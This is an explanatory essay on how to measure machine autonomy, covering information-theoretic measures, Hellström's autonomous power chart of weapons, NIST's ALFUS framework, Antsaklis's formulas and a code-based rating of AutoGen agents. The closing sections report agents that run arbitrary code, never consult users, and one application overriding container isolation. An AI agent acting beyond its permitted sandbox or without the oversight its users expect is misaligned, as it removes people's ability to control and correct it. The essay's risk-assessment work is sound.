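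Counting "if" statements can rank machines in the wrong order. Suppose a programmer adds 200 lines to the scripted robot, each of the form "if a van blocks the left side, pass on the right". The count rises by 200, but the programmer has also made 200 more decisions. The programmer could instead put all 200 cases in a table and write one line to look them up. The count would then fall to almost zero, although the robot would behave the same way. A trained network may contain few "if" statements, because its behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted in training.

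The range of situations a robot can handle is more informative, but its makers may have prepared it for each one. A fairer test would use situations they neither planned for nor included in training, so the assessor would need a record of what they prepared for. Albantakis ran a small test of this kind on simulated agents that had evolved to follow marked paths. All 97 agents that completed every training path also completed two new ones. Success on new paths still does not prove much independence, since a simple rule such as "turn left at this symbol" works on any path with the same symbols.

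The sophistication of action selection has no agreed unit. It also reflects what a machine can do more than who decided how it would do it, since programmers can write an elaborate decision process by hand.

Learning in use comes closest to Russell and Norvig's definition, and an assessor could test for it directly. Two identical robots with the same software could work for a month without updates from their makers, one in back alleys and the other on wide avenues, and then take the same driving test. A lasting difference between them, beyond the usual variation from run to run, would have to come from experience or wear.

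This test scores a frozen policy zero, even if no person wrote its rule. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) show how such a policy behaves when its surroundings change. They trained agents to reproduce a repeating sequence of three symbols that was sometimes hidden, and then changed the sequence. Most agents copied the new sequence perfectly while it was visible and went back to the old one whenever the new one was hidden.

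A machine can also learn a lot without becoming much more independent of its makers. A robot vacuum that stores a new floor plan has changed a large amount of data, but its makers decided in advance how it would use any floor plan. The choice of test matters in practice because some proposed definitions of autonomous weapons require learning.

### A measure from information theory

*Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008) tentatively proposed a general measure of autonomy. A system scores highly if its own present state, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next.

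The measure uses entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Write Sₙ for the state of the system at step n and Eₙ for the state of its environment. The measure is

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

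Here I stands for conditional mutual information. It is the amount by which knowing the system's present state reduces the uncertainty about its next state, for someone who already knows the environment's present state and its last m states. It equals the difference between two entropies:

Aₘ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, explains why the measure needs both parts. The entropy before the minus sign measures "non-heteronomy", the extent to which the environment does not determine the system's next state. A system whose states are purely random scores the maximum on this part, although it does nothing to determine its future. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains once the system's own state is known removes the contribution of randomness.

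### Four robots at a fork

Suppose four robots with different programs each come to the same fork repeatedly, and their sensors give the same reading each time. Each robot's state includes its memory and the turn it takes.

- The reflex robot always turns left.
- The coin robot makes a fair random choice on each visit.
- The memory robot finds out each morning which branch is open that day, stores the answer and follows it until evening. Each branch is open on half of the days.
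- The counter robot alternates between left and right, because a programmer wrote that it should.

The coin, memory and counter robots each turn left half the time in the long run. Someone who knows only the sensor reading therefore has an uncertainty of −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit about each robot's next turn. Knowing the robot's previous state as well removes this uncertainty for the memory robot, whose stored answer gives the turn, and for the counter robot, whose last turn gives the next one. It does not reduce the uncertainty for the coin robot.

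| Robot | Uncertainty given the reading | Uncertainty given the reading and the robot's previous state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Memory | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Counter | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The measure rightly gives the coin robot no credit for being unpredictable. But it gives the counter robot, whose programmer settled every turn, the same score as the memory robot, whose turns depend on what it learned that morning. This is because the formula compares things that vary at runtime, and a program normally stays the same. The makers' decisions enter only through the probabilities that link one state to the next, which the formula takes as given.

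The counter's score also depends on how the assessor collects the data. Ingel and colleagues base their calculations on the share of time that the agent and its environment spend in each state over the long run, which makes the counter's next turn uncertain. An assessor who started the counter from a known position and numbered the visits could predict every turn, and the score would fall to 0. The memory robot would still score 1 bit, because the assessor could not work out from its starting position and the visit number which branch was open that morning. Comparing many runs at the same numbered visit would therefore distinguish the two robots, but it would not show that a programmer wrote the memory robot's rule, "follow the stored answer".

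Using more of the environment's history makes the ranking worse for this purpose. If the history goes back to the morning, it includes which branch was open, so the memory robot's turn is no longer uncertain and its score falls to 0. The counter keeps its 1 bit under the long-run convention, however far back the history goes, because the fork always looks the same. The measure then ranks a robot with a fully written sequence above one that relies on its own percepts, the reverse of Russell and Norvig's order.

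### The measure applied to evolved and trained agents

Albantakis found the same dependence on memory in the path-following agents, which were small deterministic neural networks evolved in simulation through mutation and selection. Symbols along the path marked left and right turns. In one condition the meaning of each symbol never changed, and the agents scored close to 0. In the other two conditions the meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent generally did best by learning what a symbol meant and remembering it. These agents scored about 1 bit when Albantakis accounted for the last four sensor readings. She thinks this bit probably represents information gathered from the environment, and that it might disappear if more past readings were included.

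No programmer wrote the rules of any of these networks, yet the agents in the fixed condition scored about the same as the reflex robot. A machine can therefore score near 0 even if nobody wrote its rules, and it can score high, as the counter did, even if a programmer wrote all of them.

Ingel and colleagues' symbol-copying agents fit this pattern. When the sequence was hidden more than half the time, the autonomy score made up most of the information that the agent and its environment together gave about the agent's next state. When the sequence was usually visible, the score made up only a small part. The learning method was the same throughout, so the difference came from how much the agents had to rely on memory. A three-step counter written by a programmer to produce the same sequence would have scored the same if its internal states followed the same pattern.

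Bertschinger and colleagues state other limits themselves. Their formula works well if the system cannot influence its environment. But a mowing robot might cut a track and then follow it, and the track would predict the robot's path. The formula would credit the environment, although the robot made the track. For a system with full control over its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and using only the information that the system's present state gives about its next state:

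A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ)

When a system and its environment influence each other, observation alone cannot show which of them produced a pattern. The measure also has a causal version, for cases where the assessor knows how the parts interact. Albantakis calculated a causal version by setting agents' networks to each of their possible states, and the scores varied considerably among agents that did the same task. The causal version is better than the observational one at showing how a machine works inside, but it changes only the machine's states, not its program.

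Even the causal version cannot separate the system's contribution from the environment's when the two determine an action only in combination. For example, a robot might turn left if its memory matches its sensor reading and right if they differ. If matches and mismatches are equally common, neither the memory nor the reading alone necessarily gives any information about the turn, even though together they determine it.

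The result also depends on what the assessor counts as part of the machine. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses the two formulas to look for the boundaries of living things, and shows that both scores can only rise or stay the same as more is included in the system. Counting a remote operator as part of a delivery robot could therefore never lower the robot's score.

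A related measure, which *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) calls G-autonomy, is easier to apply to recorded data. It uses regression to test how much adding a variable's own past improves a prediction of its future based on past states of its surroundings. It has the same limitation, because a preprogrammed sequence can also be predicted from its own past.

### The objection that a program fixes everything

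Selmer Bringsjord's argument about the robot PERI, which could only hold or drop a globe as its code determined, applies to every machine described here. If a machine has no random element, its program, starting state and full sequence of inputs together determine everything it does. If maker independence required actions not to be determined in this way, all such machines would score zero, and the only way to score higher would be to add something like a coin toss. Bringsjord rejects randomness as a source of freedom, and it doesn't raise a machine's score on Bertschinger and colleagues' measure either. Defenders of maker independence therefore need to identify some other difference between machines.

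One reply is that a program can determine how a machine learns without determining what it will encounter. The two robots that spent a month on different streets have the same makers and started with the same software, so neither the makers nor the software can explain why the robots now drive differently.

Hakli and Mäkelä do not think learning removes the problem. Without an objective, a learning machine would have no reason to do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the makers supply a reward function that scores the results of the machine's actions. That function guides everything the machine learns later, and the machine cannot discard it.

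Hakli and Mäkelä draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that a person's autonomy depends partly on how the person acquired their values. In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it. Her colleague Beth chose a more varied life after years of reflection, but their dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth now thinks as Ann does and would defend her new life just as sincerely, but Mele judges that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä compare engineered robots to Beth. Even if engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, they argue, it might still not be responsible for its actions, because other agents gave it the values it reflects with.

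This is a strong argument against saying that a learning robot chose its own goals, but a weaker one against saying that it worked out its own methods. Two robots can have the same reward function and still differ greatly in how much of their driving their makers specified, which is a reason to score goals and methods separately.

Another reply is that the makers cannot predict what the machine will do. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that learning can make robots behave in ways their designers could not predict, but they deny that this makes the robots autonomous. Surprise is also weak evidence of independence, because a typing error could send the scripted robot left instead of right, and the programmer would be surprised by an instruction that he or she had written. Makers who test less will also be surprised more often. An assessor could still ask the makers to predict the machine's actions in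 a sample of situations and count their mistakes. That count matters in arguments about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly take the blame. As a measure of independence, it would need a correction for bugs and random choices.

The most contested reply compares programming to human upbringing. Sullins likens programmers to parents, who influence their children's moral decisions without being the only cause of them. Hakli and Mäkelä agree that outside forces may shape human character just as thoroughly, but they think the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and after years of bloodshed gives them up and becomes a peace activist. He could abandon the values he was raised with, whereas a robot cannot abandon its reward function.

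But people also have drives that they did not choose and cannot simply give up, such as the wish to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion in Mele's sense does not require another agent behind it, so they cannot exempt these drives just because they came from evolution rather than an engineer. They could answer that people also act on many values they can revise, while everything a robot does derives from an objective it cannot change. That answer would need evidence about the particular robot's design. They present their argument as a diagnosis of the common intuition that robots are not moral agents and do not claim to have settled the question.

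An assessor has to record separately who determined the machine's moves, the rule that produces them and the objective. The makers of the scripted robot determined all three. The planner's makers determined the rule and the objective but not the moves, and the makers of a robot that learns in use determined the objective and only part of the rule. All of these robots would get the same score if the assessor looked only at the objective.

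## Weighing how much a machine can do on its own

A steam-engine governor and a self-driving taxi can both work without an operator, so they may score the same on operator independence. To tell them apart, an assessor also has to weigh what each machine does on its own. Hellström proposed autonomous power for this purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the control engineer Panos Antsaklis have published alternatives that take more work to apply.

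### The parts of autonomous power

Hellström defines autonomous power as "the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" that an agent can perform on its own. Actions are the agent's effects on the world. A floodgate can only open and close, while a household robot might open doors, carry plates and wipe tables. Interactions are the agent's awareness of events around it and its adaptation to them. Decisions refer to the algorithm that controls what the agent does in different situations. A more complex algorithm gives the agent more autonomous power, and the ability to learn from experience indirectly does the same. The phrase "on its own" reflects the everyday meaning of autonomy, the ability to act independently.

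Hellström wanted to identify the machines that raise moral questions, but using independence as the only criterion would include some very simple machines, such as the landmine. He argues that independence is of limited value unless the agent can also perceive its environment and act in it. Levels of automation did not solve this problem because they leave out the difficulty of the task. Hellström notes that Sheridan included task difficulty in a wider analysis of automation but not in the scale itself.

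Hellström's categories overlap. If a delivery robot slows down on ice, it is adapting to its surroundings, which he counts under interactions, and also choosing an action, which he counts under decisions. An assessor who gave full credit under both headings would count one ability twice.

Complexity is also a doubtful measure of decisions, because a programmer can make code longer without changing what the machine does. Without reading the code, an assessor could grade what Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, calls the abstraction gap. This is the distance between a user's request, which is usually abstract ("take me to the airport"), and the machine's own actions, which are small and specific, such as braking and steering. The gap is narrow for a thermostat, which only has to compare two temperatures, and wide for a car that has to turn one sentence into thousands of movements.

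### The chart of lethality against autonomous power

Hellström placed several weapons and robots on a chart with autonomous power along the bottom and lethality up the side. He uses "lethality" to mean a machine's physical ability to kill when someone uses it as intended, and suggests thinking of it as the expected number of casualties. An airliner therefore has low lethality, even though someone could kill thousands of people with it.

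Knives, guns and crossbows have the least autonomous power. Hellström gives the crossbow slightly more than zero because it carries the arrow to the target by itself. Ordinary bombs have a little more, since they explode in response to something in their environment. Cruise missiles rank well above these. A Tomahawk compares the height of the ground beneath it with a stored map and, near the target, compares camera images with stored pictures. Phalanx, a ship-defence gun, and the SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun, rank higher because they can detect, classify and fire on targets. Fictional robots like the Terminator and R2D2 rank highest, with autonomous power close to a human's. Autonomous power is independent of lethality, so the Terminator can have more autonomous power than Phalanx and still be less lethal.

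A dotted line marks off the machines that can kill and have enough autonomous power to do so through their own complex decisions. This group includes Phalanx and the SGR-1. It excludes SWORDS, a remotely controlled ground robot that can carry a machine gun, because it has too little autonomous power, and robot vacuum cleaners, because they are not lethal enough. Hellström thinks the excluded machines can still raise moral problems, and mentions the threat that unarmed surveillance drones pose to privacy. The line matters to his argument because he expects people to blame a robot more as its autonomous power increases.

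Hellström calls both concepts in the chart vaguely defined, says he placed the machines by intuition, and warns that the axes are not necessarily linear. A machine twice as far along the axis as another may not have twice the autonomous power. He accepts that people could argue about the exact positions and offers the chart mainly to illustrate the general idea.

Two of Hellström's placements show why a second assessor might draw a different chart. He gave SWORDS low autonomous power. By his own description it could navigate by satellite, but soldiers steered it and fired its weapons by remote control. The SGR-1 also has a manual mode, but he placed it according to what it can do in automatic mode. He rated SWORDS by how people used it and the SGR-1 by what it could do. The word "capable" in his definition supports rating by capability, which would move SWORDS to the right.

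A single position also has to cover everything a machine does. The cruise missile's position reflects its ability to navigate, while Phalanx's reflects its ability to decide when to fire. An armed aircraft that flies itself but fires only on an operator's command could fall beyond the dotted line because of its navigation alone. To apply the line as Hellström describes it, an assessor would have to score only the functions that lead to the killing.

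### What a usable score would need

Autonomous power has no units, so two assessors who disagree about a machine can't settle the matter without written descriptions of each step on each scale. The following scale from 0 to 4 is an illustration. Hellström did not propose such a scale.

| Score | Actions | Interactions | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect on its surroundings | Senses nothing | Repeats one sequence |
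| 1 | One simple act | One on–off signal | One condition triggers one act |
| 2 | A few acts of one kind | A few separate readings | Fixed rules combine several conditions |
| 3 | Many acts of several kinds | A changing scene in familiar conditions | Plans several steps ahead |
| 4 | Combines acts in new ways | A changing scene in unfamiliar conditions | Plans ahead and learns from the results |

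Two invented machines illustrate the scoring. A floodgate controller scores 1 for actions because it can only raise and lower one gate. It scores 4 for interactions because it follows rain radar, river gauges and cameras, even in weather it has not encountered before. It also scores 4 for decisions because it plans water releases days ahead and learns from each flood. A warehouse robot scores 3 on every scale because it drives around and lifts, stacks and labels boxes, tracks people and other vehicles in a familiar building, and plans its route but does not learn.

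| How the assessor combines the scores | Floodgate controller (1, 4, 4) | Warehouse robot (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 9 | 9 |
| Multiply them | 16 | 27 |
| Take the lowest | 1 | 3 |

The machines tie under addition, and the warehouse robot scores higher under the other two rules. Each rule assumes something about how the abilities work together. Addition lets a clever algorithm make up for a lack of available actions. Multiplication makes each ability more valuable when the others are strong, and gives zero to a machine that lacks any one of them. Taking the lowest score treats the weakest ability as the limit on the whole machine. Hellström's remark that self-rule has little value without perception and action gives a reason to doubt addition, but he does not choose a rule.

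Another problem with multiplication is that the scores are only ranks, like Sheridan and Verplank's levels. If the assessor decided that the top step was a bigger achievement and relabelled it 6, the descriptions would stay the same, but the floodgate controller would now score 36 against the robot's 27. It would also score higher under addition, by 13 to 9. The lowest-score rule would still give the controller 1 and the robot 3 because it depends only on the order of the steps, although it assumes that a 3 for actions is comparable to a 3 for decisions.

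The assessor can avoid these choices when one machine scores at least as high as the other on every scale. A warehouse robot with scores of (3, 3, 3) beats or equals one with (2, 3, 3) under all three rules, whatever numbers the assessor assigns to the steps. But many interesting comparisons will be like the one with the floodgate, in which each machine scores higher on at least one scale.

Assessors also need a rule for what counts as "on its own". Suppose the water company requires an engineer to approve every movement of the gate. On a strict reading, the controller now performs no actions on its own, so its scores become (0, 4, 4). Adding the scores now gives 8 instead of 9, while multiplying them gives 0 instead of 16. An assessor who scored what the controller could do if left alone would keep the original scores.

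### ALFUS: missions, surroundings and human independence

NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) is a much more detailed attempt at the same problem. A working group of government laboratories, users and contractors developed it over 17 workshops, starting in 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004) set out its vocabulary. The group later became a subcommittee of the Society of Automotive Engineers' committee on unmanned systems.

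The group began with "levels of autonomy" and ended up renaming its central concept "contextual autonomous capability". Its reason resembles Hellström's. A washing machine needs no help during a wash, but the group did not think this alone should give it a high level of autonomy. The framework therefore describes a machine on three axes:

- Human independence is how little people do during the mission. Its metrics include the share of mission time that operators spend intervening, the share of planning they do, and how detailed their instructions are.
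- Mission complexity covers matters such as the number of subtasks, the decisions involved, the need to cooperate with other machines, and the ability to replan.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, interference with communications, and how quickly any of these change.

NIST reserves the term "autonomy level" for human independence and treats the other two axes as context for that level. A fully independent ant and a fully independent robot could have the same autonomy level, but their missions and surroundings would be very different.

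The axes can distinguish machines with the same level of automation. The rescue drone would score higher for environmental complexity in a storm than on a calm bay, even if its level of automation stayed the same.

One proposed metric for the environment is the solution ratio, the number of moves open to a robot divided by the number that serve its mission. A robot in a flat, empty field can go anywhere, so its ratio is 1. If only three of 12 possible directions avoided the rubble, the ratio would be 4. If no direction works, the ratio is infinite. NIST considered this metric insufficient because a robot crossing a narrow bridge may have a ratio of 1 and still need great precision. The group therefore added grades of difficulty, and its example of a "highly restrictive" route is a bridge only 5 per cent wider than the vehicle.

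To score a mission, the assessor breaks it down into subtasks, scores the smallest ones on each metric, and averages the results back up to the whole mission. NIST shows part of the calculation for a military scouting mission. The subtask of moving to a position at a safe distance scores 6 on one metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

This divides by the number of metrics, 2. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. A subtask that scored a perfect 10 on both metrics would get 11 by NIST's method, which is above the top of the scale. The group listed whether weights should add up to a fixed number as an unsolved problem, and allowed only weights of 0 and 1 until it had written better guidance.

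NIST also faced the problem of combining unlike scores. It asked whether three designs with very different strengths should count as equivalent because their scores all add up to 15. This table adds the products and lowest scores to NIST's example.

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |
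| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 80 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 84 | 2 |

The group left the question open but generally thought that a single number oversimplifies. It also saw that averages can mislead within one axis. A machine with poor perception may be unable to support complex tactical behaviour however good its tactical software is, and NIST then recommends using the lower score.

### What ALFUS gains and what it costs

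ALFUS's main advantage over autonomous power is that a reader can see where a result comes from. An ALFUS assessment keeps separate scores for the mission, the surroundings and the people, along with the individual metrics behind each score. Hellström's chart gives Phalanx a single horizontal position and doesn't show how much of it comes from the system's sensors, its algorithm or the absence of an operator.

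Separate scores are also better for matching a machine to a job. NIST suggests that risk rises with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine offers on any axis. Suppose a rescue mission requires 5 for mission complexity, 7 for environmental complexity and 4 for human independence, a total of 16. A robot that scores 7, 4 and 6 has a higher total, 17, but falls three points short on environmental complexity and might get stuck in rubble.

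Applying the framework takes a lot of work. It lists about 17 metrics, so a mission with 20 basic subtasks could require 340 separate scores, and these would cover only that mission in one set of surroundings. NIST considered rating a machine by averaging over every mission it performs, and acknowledged that an exhaustive version would take "an enormous amount of effort".

Many of the scales are also incomplete. The framework gives the solution ratio's scale only as "to be defined", and it leaves open whether an operator's workload should depend on mouse clicks, the number of screens or the time spent looking away. The existing descriptions can conflict. In a reference table for human independence, operators who interact for 6 to 35 per cent of the time belong to a high grade, but operators who approve decisions belong to the grade below, which covers interaction times of 36 to 65 per cent.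 If the rescue drone's operator worked for 12 minutes of an hour-long search, the 20 per cent share would put the drone in the high grade, but the need for approval before each drop would put it in the lower one.

The axes also overlap. NIST accepts that a mission always takes place somewhere, so rough ground can raise the scores for both the mission and the environment. How hard a place is also depends on the machine, since a large vehicle crosses wide ditches more easily but a small one can use narrow bridges. The group could not decide whether a ground vehicle should lose points because it cannot fly.

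ALFUS has two more drawbacks for Hellström's purpose. Its definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so ALFUS could not score the cruise missile on his chart. The ALFUS group had also not agreed whether learning is one of a machine's basic autonomous abilities, while Hellström counts it towards autonomous power. A scout robot that learned its methods and one that followed hand-written rules could get the same ALFUS scores if they handled the same missions with the same amount of help.

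### Antsaklis: goals, uncertainty and intervention

An account from control engineering, the design of systems that keep something steady or on course despite disturbances, has far fewer elements. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve all the goals under all the uncertainties without outside intervention. The goals may include a probability, such as staying stable 95 per cent of the time.

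He compares "autonomous" to "optimal". We need to know a machine's goals and the conditions it faces to say whether it is autonomous, just as we need to know whether the aim is to save time or fuel to say whether a route is optimal. In his example, an airport train runs on rails along a protected track, so the main uncertainty is the flow of passengers at each station. A car travelling between two places has to deal with traffic lights, bad weather, pedestrians and other drivers, which makes the same kind of goal much harder to achieve without help. If there were no uncertainty, engineers could program every movement in advance.

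Antsaklis turns the definition into a formula. Write M_G for a measure of the goals a system achieves, and M_U for a measure of the uncertainties under which it achieves them. The level of autonomy, L, is

L = M_G × M_U

The measure of goals, M_G, should reflect their number, complexity and importance, and the measure of uncertainties, M_U, should reflect their number, size and frequency. A car's cruise control has one modest goal, to hold a steady speed, and can handle gentle slopes. Handling steep hills as well would raise M_U, and keeping a safe distance from the car in front would raise M_G.

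He gives an equivalent formula for cases in which it is easier to observe the help that a machine needs. Write M_I for a measure of the interventions required to reach the goals. If a system that copes with more uncertainty needs proportionally less help, then M_I × M_U = 1, and

L = M_G / M_I

An ordinary home thermostat can provide comfort at low energy cost if the residents adjust it whenever they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat that senses whether anyone is at home reaches the same goal with fewer adjustments, so it is more autonomous.

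Antsaklis deliberately leaves out how a system achieves its goals. This is the clearest difference from Hellström, who gives credit for the complexity of the algorithm. On Antsaklis's measure, two cars that complete the same journeys in the same conditions would have the same level, even if one used a neural network and the other used simple rules. An assessor can test the cars without access to their software, and programmers cannot raise a car's level by writing more complicated code. But the measure is of little use for drawing Hellström's dotted line, which depends on whether a killing results from a complex internal decision.

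### How the choice of numbers changes the ranking

Some comparisons on this account need no numbers. If two machines achieve the same goals, the one that handles every disturbance the other can, plus others, is more autonomous. Antsaklis accepts that comparison is harder when the goals also differ. The assessor then has to put numbers on M_G and M_U, and reasonable choices can rank the machines in opposite orders.

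Suppose robot A can carry out five equally important errands in any of four kinds of traffic, and robot B can carry out three such errands in any of eight. If we multiply the number of errands by the number of kinds of traffic, A scores 5 × 4 = 20 and B scores 3 × 8 = 24. Here the number of kinds of traffic measures uncertainty, but Antsaklis suggests entropy as another possible measure. If all the kinds of traffic are equally likely, four of them have an entropy of 2 bits and eight have 3 bits. A then scores 5 × 2 = 10 and B scores 3 × 3 = 9, so A ranks higher.

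His own worked example has a similar weakness. He applies the formulas to the car industry's six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). He sets M_G at 10 throughout because the goal is always to drive as well as a person under any normal road conditions. In one version he assigns M_U values that rise almost evenly from 0.1 to 10, and in another he assigns M_I values that fall almost evenly from 10 to 0.1.

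| Driving level | L from evenly rising uncertainty | L from evenly falling intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Both versions rank the levels in the same order and give the same values at the two ends, but they differ at every level in between. Moving from level 4 to level 5 raises a car's autonomy by a quarter in one column and multiplies it by 20 in the other. Antsaklis notes that the second version drops the assumption that M_I × M_U equals 1. At level 4, for instance, the product is 2 × 8 = 16. Neither set of values comes from measurements of cars, so the table shows how the formulas work but not how far apart the levels are.

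Real measurements would require many tests. An assessor with six goals and ten disturbances would need 60 tests to try each goal under each disturbance. Disturbances also occur together, as when a driver meets roadworks in fog, and testing each goal under all 45 pairs would add another 270 tests. The assessor would still have to decide how much each goal matters. This approach would involve less paperwork than ALFUS but many more hours with the machine.

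The two formulas also give different results when people intervene for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. The engineer who approves each movement of the floodgate may be there because of a company rule, and the controller might manage equally well alone. If the assessor counts every approval, M_I is high and the level of autonomy is low. Antsaklis's definition refers to the intervention a system needs, which would be close to zero here. His measure, read strictly, is about what a machine could do without help, so it can give a high score to a machine that nobody allows to act alone.

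### Whether capability belongs in a measure of autonomy

Hellström, NIST and Antsaklis all include something besides the absence of people in their measures. Feng and colleagues think this confuses two things that developers can control separately. They distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the tools an AI agent has. In their example, an agent with only a calculator has little agency, however long it runs unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers who want to limit risk can take away tools or require more consultation, and a combined score would not show which they had done.

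An article in the aviation trade publication eVTOL News goes further and rejects degrees of autonomy. It argues that an actor performs a task either autonomously or under supervision, and that autonomy exists only when the user delegates the authority to act. This keeps capability out of the definition, but it also discards useful information about the supervisor, because it does not distinguish a machine that waits for approval from one that acts unless the operator objects.

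Hellström's examples show how authority and ability can be confused. He applies autonomous power to people as well as machines, and says politicians have a lot of it because they can choose freely among many possible actions. By the same reasoning, soldiers under strict orders have little. But strict orders do not make a soldier less able to plan or shoot. In this example autonomous power depends on what the person is allowed to do, while the definition refers to what an agent can do.

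One good argument for counting ability is that it affects how long a machine can go without help. Molina grades autonomy in five levels according to the user's involvement, but adds that a system is also more autonomous if it works correctly in more diverse situations. A car that can complete a journey both on a clear motorway and in dense city traffic has more autonomy than one that can manage only the motorway.

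An ordinary count of interventions would show much of this difference if the assessor chose suitable journeys. Suppose 60 per cent of a commuter's route is motorway and the rest is in the city. On the motorway, neither car needs its driver. Over the whole route, the less capable car needs its driver for 40 per cent of the distance and the other car never does. Stating the route and the conditions therefore captures part of what Molina uses diversity to measure, but a count of interventions still leaves out how many different things a machine can do and the harm it can cause.

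That last gap explains why risk assessors keep returning to combined measures. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* describes Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" as a scheme with autonomy as a central axis of both capability and risk. Feng and colleagues observed in 2025 that the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a risk threshold. An unsupervised calculator and an unsupervised agent with access to a bank account are equally autonomous in Feng and colleagues' sense, but the agent poses a greater risk to the bank. Hellström was right that measuring independence alone cannot identify the machines that deserve most concern.

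The two quantities need not be combined into one number. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey of AI agents around five separate dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. These cover nearly all of Hellström's ingredients, but keeping them separate lets a reader see that an agent is strong on one and weak on another. ALFUS's three axes allow the same. The drawback is that separate scores often don't determine which of two machines ranks higher, so anyone who has to rank machines still needs a rule for combining the scores.

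Feng and colleagues suggest reporting both through a certificate, issued by an outside body, that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to supply a working copy for testing and evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. If the developer added a new tool, the certificate would no longer be valid, even if the user's role had not changed. The autonomy level would still describe the user's involvement, but it would apply only to an agent with known capabilities.

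The separation matters most when someone changes the rules under which a machine works. Suppose the water company drops the approval step during a staff shortage. The floodgate controller immediately becomes independent of its operator, although its sensors, algorithm and single gate have not changed. If the company had recorded only the operator's involvement, it would not know how well the controller manages alone in a storm. It could have found out by testing the controller without approvals in simulation while the engineer was still approving its decisions.

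## Collecting the evidence and checking the score

An assessor can get the facts behind a score by testing the machine in simulation, reading the makers' specifications, inspecting the code, and studying records of the machine in use, though each of these sources can be misleading.

| Source | What an assessor can learn | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | How much the makers meant the machine to do alone | The machine may behave differently, and updates can overtake the documents |
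| Code | Which limits and approvals the programmers built in | Some behaviour appears only when the machine runs |
| Tests | What the machine can do in chosen conditions | Real work may be messier than the test |
| Records of use | What the machine and its users did | Users, settings and tasks change, and some helpers leave no record |

### Intended and actual autonomy

A specification describes the autonomy the makers intended. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that a machine may be more or less autonomous at runtime than its design states. A delivery robot designed to cross roads alone may have an operator who takes over at every crossing because the local traffic is heavy. A robot designed for constant supervision may work alone whenever its supervisor is busy.

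Updates can also change a machine before its documentation is revised. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, sometimes stops to ask its user a question. Alders (2026) reports in *Claude Code* that version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, let the agent continue if the user did not answer within 60 seconds. Anthropic updated the documentation only afterwards, so an assessor who relied on it in the meantime would have missed the change.

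### Inspecting an agent's code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried scoring AI agents without running them, which costs less than testing and avoids any damage the agents might do. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. Five were popular and five they considered significant, so the sample was not random.

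Three researchers searched each application's code for particular settings and rated the application on five attributes, each with three levels of autonomy. The table gives the number of applications at each level after the raters agreed.

| Attribute | What the raters wanted to know | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can the agent only converse, use preset tools, or run any code? | 0 | 2 | 8 |
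| Environment | Does a software container separate the agent from the computer it runs on, and are there further limits? | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Orchestration | Do exchanges between agents follow a fixed order, stop at a limit, or continue indefinitely? | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Human involvement | Do agents consult the user always, only about stopping, or never? | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Observability | Do users get a display, are there only logs, or is there neither? | 5 | 5 | 0 |

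Most of the applications could run any code, and most never consulted the user. The developers generally kept AutoGen's default settings, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs an agent's code inside a container. Someone who read only AutoGen's documentation would have thought Composio was more restricted than it was.

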